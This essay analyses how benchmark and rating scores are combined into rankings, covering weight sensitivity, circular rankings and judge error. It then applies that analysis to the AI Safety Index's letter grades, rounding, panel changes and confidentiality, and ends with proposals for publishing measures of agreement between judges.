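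At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and measures. This becomes less likely as the number of models grows. With three measures, the share of rankings that were single-peaked fell from 93% for three models to 23% for nine. Pairwise majority is often consistent even when all three conditions fail. For nine models, it was consistent 80% of the time with three measures and 58% of the time with four, where ties become possible.

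When the comparisons form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets, only 40 gave a consistent ranking of seven methods, but 61 had a method that beat all the others. If no model does, the organiser can publish a shortlist and let users choose from it by their own priorities. The shortlist is the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group.

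### Diversity and stability

Averaging scores prevents circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the ranking can still be unstable. Zhang and Hardt tested how far a ranking could move by adding random labels to some of a benchmark's tasks and searching for the mixture of noise that changed the overall ranking most. Random labels shrink the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order, so they affect the average in the same way as giving the task a lower weight.

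Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models differently were much less stable. Across seven real benchmarks and three reference cases, the correlation between how much the tasks disagreed and how much the ranking changed was 0.96. On SuperGLUE, where the tasks mostly agreed, no model moved by more than a third of the table's length in the worst case. On the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, one model moved by 86% of the table's length.

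These are worst cases, in which a task could lose 99% of its weight or more. Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45% of the table. People who disagree about priorities could easily choose weights that differ by a factor of two.

Zhang and Hardt also studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat others, which gives the same order as the Borda count. They took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. In more than half the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of that group or more. These moves could be small, because seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top group had five and a move of two places was enough.

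If all categories rank the systems in the same order, no set of weights can change the overall ranking, but the extra categories add little. Categories that rank the systems very differently are informative, but they make the total depend heavily on the weights, so a panel that chose its categories to capture different qualities should expect an unstable total.

### The case for a single number

People who buy, approve or fund a system need an overall judgment of it. If the organiser doesn't weight the categories, each reader will, often without noticing. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them. A single number is also easier to remember and report than eight, and a developer can't present only its best category if the total appears beside it.

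Averaging over categories also reduces error. If the average of three judges' scores has a standard error of 0.29 points in each of eight categories, and the errors are independent, the mean of the eight categories has a standard error of 0.10. In practice the gain is smaller, because a judge who likes an answer tends to mark it up in several categories.

The strongest defence of an average over categories is that the categories are highly correlated, because the choice of weights then hardly matters. Suppose two categories have equally spread scores, and one total weights them 70% and 30% while another weights them 30% and 70%. If the categories have a correlation of 0.9, the two totals have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.72 if the categories are uncorrelated, and to 0.35 if their correlation is −0.5. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that AI benchmark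 results often vary along only a few dimensions, sometimes nearly one.

The correlation between categories needs checking when the marks come from experts. One psychiatrist's marks for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, perhaps because a general impression of each answer influenced both. The organiser can remove the effect of a single judge's impressions by comparing one judge's marks for empathy with another judge's marks for boundaries. The organiser can also compute the correlation among the leading systems alone, because categories that are positively correlated across a wide field may be unrelated, or even negatively correlated, among the few systems a buyer is considering.

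### Checks on the total

The most useful check is to vary the weights and report the range of ranks that each system can reach. For the four systems W, X, Y and Z, the results are as follows:

| System | Correctness | Safety | Mean | Ranks, any weights | Ranks, correctness 40 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| X | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
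| W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 4 | 4 |

X and Y have the same mean, but X can finish anywhere from first to last depending on how the categories are weighted. If the weights stay between 40% and 60%, only the order of X and Y can change. The range of weights should come from the judges or the intended users, and the organiser should set it before seeing the scores, because a narrow enough range makes any ranking look stable.

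With two categories, the organiser can also report the weight on correctness at which two systems change places. This weight is 50% for X and Y and 75% for X and Z, so X and Z tie only for someone who cares three times as much about correctness as about safety. With more categories, a computer can draw thousands of sets of weights from the agreed range and count how often each system takes each place.

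The organiser should test the method of combining scores in the same way. If the arithmetic and geometric means rank two systems differently, at least one of the systems probably has a serious weakness that readers should know about. The organiser should also test the effect of errors in the scores, because first place is often more secure than the full ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the exam questions at random and recalculated all three measures, the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

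The category profile belongs in the same table as the total, so that readers can see that X's 3 and Y's 3 mean different things and can apply their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks that let users request the weights for a comparison. A hospital could then give safety 80% of the weight, which would drop X to last place with a total of 1.8.

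## What do the published grades of the AI Safety Index support?

The AI Safety Index averages grades over judges and then over categories, and publishes only the averages. These averages are good evidence that three companies are ahead of the other six. They are much weaker evidence for the order of companies with similar grades, and a change of judges could explain several of the shifts in grades between editions.

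The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of the AI Safety Index since late 2024. It wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its summary of the July 2026 edition. Journalists often present the grades like those on a school report. Fortune (2025) likened the December 2025 edition to a poor report card, and eWeek put the top grade in its headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic scored highest but that the industry fails to combat "existential" threats.

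### From evidence to a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The grading sheets described absolute standards, so the judges were not meant to grade on a curve.

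Judges graded only the categories in their field and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each category. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
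|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
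| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The categories have equal weight, so an indicator counts for more in a category with fewer indicators. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a judge treats all indicators in a category alike, each existential safety indicator makes up about 4% of the total and each information sharing indicator less than 2%.

### What the letters do to the numbers

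The AI Safety Index report gives OpenAI two different overall grades for the same score of 2.28. The table shows a C, with an arrow marking a fall since winter, while the text of the results chapter gives a C+. The Future of Life Institute's live scorecard also shows a C.

The C follows the Future of Life Institute's usual practice of rounding down. In the winter 2025 edition, which has numbers for every category, each score gets the highest letter grade whose value it reaches. A C+ stands for 2.3, so a score of 2.28 is a C, as it was for Google DeepMind's information sharing in that edition.

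Rounding scores down to a letter grade is normal, but some of the index's best-known findings depend on it. If the institute gave each score the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would move up a step. Anthropic's 2.66 would become a B-, putting one company above a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that the three failing companies came one each from the United States, China and Europe, a pattern that depends on rounding down.

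The top grade also depends on the choice of categories. The institute includes existential safety because it considers planning for such risks urgent, although it notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this category. Without it, Anthropic would average between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- even after rounding down.

The letter grades hide differences between scores as well as exaggerate them. Alibaba Cloud's letters equal or beat Z.ai's in every category, yet Z.ai ranks higher. The ranking could still be correct, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, more than twice the range of a D or a C, and Z.ai has three Fs. If it is correct, Z.ai must have gained enough fractions of a point within its letter grades to make up for its lower governance grade. The 2026 report doesn't print numerical category scores, so readers can't see in which categories it did so.

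### How far one judge can move a company

The report doesn't give the number of judges per category. If there were five and one of them raised a grade by 0.3, the usual step between adjacent grades, the category average would rise by 0.06 and the total by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The step from F to D- is 0.7, so a one-step change has the most effect at the bottom of the table, where most of the Fs are.

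| Judges in the category | Effect of a 0.3 step on the total | Effect of F to D- on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+. With five judges per category, it would probably have reached a C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by a step.

Larger gaps need a different calculation, because many grades could be off at once. Suppose five judges in each category grade all nine companies, so that a judge's general strictness does not affect the difference between companies. Suppose also that chance and a judge's particular views move each grade by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If these errors are independent across categories, the difference between two companies' totals has a standard error of 0.13 points. If the same five people grade every category, and each favors or disfavors a company by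 the same amount in all of them, the standard error is 0.32 points.

Twice the standard error, a common threshold for a clear difference, is therefore between 0.26 and 0.63. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta (0.69) and Anthropic's lead over Meta (1.34) are both above that range, while Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) falls within it. The 0.5 is an assumption that the institute could replace with a measured value in an afternoon.

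The top three also beat Meta in every category, so no choice of category weights could put Meta ahead of them. Meta's lead over Z.ai does depend on the weights, because Z.ai did better on current harms. Z.ai would tie with Meta if that category had somewhere between 38% and 49% of the weight instead of a sixth.

### Traces of the hidden grades

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. None of the three editions since July 2025 reports in its method or results chapters how much the judges' grades differed or how many judges graded each category. The winter edition does say that a category score required at least three judges. The July 2026 edition describes the averaging in nearly the same words but leaves out the three-judge minimum.

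The decimals in the two 2025 editions partly show how many judges contributed to each score. Each letter grade converts to a number with one decimal place, so an average of two grades must be a multiple of 0.05, and an average of five must end in an even hundredth. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, all the scores for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance are multiples of 0.05. Two judges would always produce this pattern. Four or six could, but among so many scores they would almost certainly have produced some other decimals. The scores for existential safety are consistent with three judges. Most of the published averages therefore probably rest on the grades of two people, although the panel had six members.

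If only two people graded risk assessment, some of their grades can be worked out. Google DeepMind scored 1.8, so its two grades added up to 3.6, and the only pair of letters with that sum is a D+ and a C+. OpenAI scored 2.2, and the closest pair of grades with that average is a C- and a B-. The two judges would therefore have been at least a full grade point apart on both companies, though one may simply have been stricter.

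The winter panel seems to have been larger in most categories. Its governance scores could be averages of five grades or of all eight judges' grades. Its scores for current harms could be averages of three grades but not of five. In information sharing, seven of the eight scores could be averages of five grades, but Meta's 0.85 could not. One of five judges may have skipped Meta. If so, Meta's average came from a different panel than its rivals' averages, which is the problem that corrections for judges' severity address when marks are missing. The scores would also fit eight judges who each graded every company. The institute could say which explanation is right without revealing any grades.

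### What the arrows compare

The table in the July 2026 report shows each company's winter grade, with an arrow if the letter has changed.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Down |
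| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Down |

OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud lost more and get none. The arrow shows only that a score crossed a boundary between grades. The scorecard uses pluses and minuses, but the Future of Life Institute's web page explains the grades with whole letters only, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. With whole letters, OpenAI would have had a C both times, and so no arrow.

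Seven of the eight companies lost points. The institute attributes this to companies retreating from their commitments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did all weaken earlier pledges to pause development. But a stricter panel would produce the same pattern, and the panel changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman graded in winter but not in summer, and Robert Trager joined for the summer. If one of five judges in a category is replaced by someone a full point stricter, every company loses 0.2 points in that category and 0.03 overall, which alone would be enough to account for OpenAI's fall.

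A new panel explains xAI's loss of half a point less convincingly, because the change in strictness would have to be far larger and spare the leading companies. Some of that loss may come from the survey. xAI failed to return it for the first time, and answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing. xAI's score in that category fell from 2.20 to between 1.0 and 1.3, which lowered its overall score by 0.15 to 0.20 points. Meta answered after skipping the winter survey, and its information sharing grade rose from D- to D+, which explains between a third and two-thirds of its overall gain. Other things changed too. For example, the judges noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to AI risk after a change of leadership. But the arrows probably reflect, in part, whether a company cooperated with the institute.

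DeepSeek's fall is harder to explain, because it was the largest of any company and the report describes no comparable deterioration at DeepSeek. The institute added two indicators to current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. DeepSeek faces US allegations of military ties, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud face similar allegations and their grades for current harms went up.

Moving an indicator to another domain can matter as much as adding a new one. The summer 2025 edition counted lobbying on AI laws under governance. Its judges gave lobbying considerable weight, crediting Anthropic and xAI for their positions and marking down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By winter the institute had moved this indicator to information sharing.

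| Company | Governance, summer 2025 | Governance, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.70 | 2.82 |
| xAI | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 1.70 | 2.54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 0.85 | 1.28 |

Both companies that the indicator had helped scored lower, and all three that it had hurt scored higher. The panel also gained two members, and some companies disclosed more about their whistleblowing policies, so the move can't explain everything. But Anthropic's governance score fell by almost a full point in the same half-year that the institute praised it for improving its governance.

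Comparisons over longer periods are even weaker. The first edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2024, had 42 indicators, and the later ones had 33, 35 and 37. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels, so a trend among returning judges would be based on at most four people.

### Discretion and confidentiality

The institute sets no fixed weights, so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. One judge in 2025 gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. A fixed formula might have given equal weight to understanding a risk and having the power to act on it.

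Because the weighting is flexible, two judges can interpret the same evidence the same way and still give different grades. In its summer 2025 edition, the institute admitted that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". The 2026 edition describes a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent across judges and categories.

The judges' published comments contain disputes about what should count for or against a company. Some judges found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A company with no evidence either way could get an F or a middling grade, depending on which view a judge takes. The index has counted releasing a model's weights for anyone to download as support for outside safety research, but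 two judges in winter 2025 asked whether it does more harm than good. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell how much this dispute contributed to Mistral's last place.

The institute gives no reason for keeping individual judges' grades confidential. An obvious one is that the judges work in a small field where the companies they grade hire their students, fund research and control access to models. A judge who might have to defend an F in public could be tempted to give a D. This is a good reason to withhold names, but a much weaker reason to withhold every measure of agreement.

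Even if the judges agreed perfectly, their grades might not measure safety accurately. The institute relies mostly on public information, can't verify companies' claims and admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights from theft, so the institute can't assess this. It also describes the benchmarks in the "current harms" category as a minimum, since they miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

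The choice of judges may also affect the results. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A shared preference for companies whose leaders talk openly about extreme risks could change the ranking, whereas equal strictness with every company would only lower the grades. Having a few experts with different views on AI risk grade the same sheets would show how much the results depend on the judges' views.

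### What fixed rules gain and lose

Other organisations leave raters much less discretion when they score the same companies. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped under the same four headings that the index uses. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. With a score for each criterion, a company can see where it lost points and dispute the result, whereas a judge for the index has to turn all of this into one letter.

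In 2025 the index used SaferAI's assessment as evidence, but its own judges set the grades. The institute attributed the differences between the two sets of scores to its panel's weighting. This suggests that weights matter, but nobody can confirm it without the judges' weights.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a compromise in which the rubric specifies what graders must look at but leaves them to judge how good it is. It has seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators, and a grader gives a letter grade on each criterion.

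The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to scoring by fixed rules. Its first edition (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of ten AI developers disclosed. Two researchers answered every question independently and agreed on about 85% of the 1,000 verdicts. The average developer scored 37 out of 100, so chance would produce about 53% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.68. The researchers settled their differences by discussion and let the companies contest their scores before publication. The AI Safety Index has no comparable figure for agreement between its judges.

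As with the standards for news sources, judges agree more easily on narrow questions, such as whether a company has published a document, than on whether its safety plan is credible. A fixed list of criteria also gives developers a clear way to earn points without becoming safer, and it is slow to reflect events that its designers didn't foresee. When companies weakened their pledges to pause, the judges on the AI Safety Index could lower their grades as much as they thought right, whereas fixed weights would have limited the deduction to the points assigned to that criterion.

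Even when the questions stay the same, a change in how the information is collected can distort a trend. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between October 2023 and May 2024, but by May developers were submitting reports about themselves, so researchers no longer had to search for the information. Some of the increase was new disclosure, and some may have come from the information being easier to find.

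The AI Safety Index could measure agreement between its experts without removing their discretion. Before giving a category grade, judges would score each indicator and state how much weight they give it. This would separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about priorities.

### Figures that would not identify anyone

The institute already holds the grades it would need to publish the following for each edition:

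- **The number of judges** for each category, and any company that one of them skipped.
- **Category scores to two decimals**, as in both 2025 editions.
- **The typical spread of grades** in each category, with and without differences in strictness.
- **The reliability of each category's average**, with a confidence interval that reflects how few companies and judges there are.
- **Each company's highest and lowest total** in a leave-one-judge-out check, and the resulting range of ranks.
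- **The change since the last edition among returning judges**, on indicators that appear in both.

The leave-one-out range would be the most useful to ordinary readers. If Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swapped places depending on which judge was left out, the institute could report them as tied. Readers would have better reason to trust Anthropic's lead over OpenAI if it held every time.

Publishing the spread of grades for each company could reveal how an individual judge voted. With three judges, a reader can work out the third grade from the average, the highest and the lowest, and might guess who gave it from the judges' specialities. Publishing a single figure for the spread in each category, pooled over all nine companies, avoids this.
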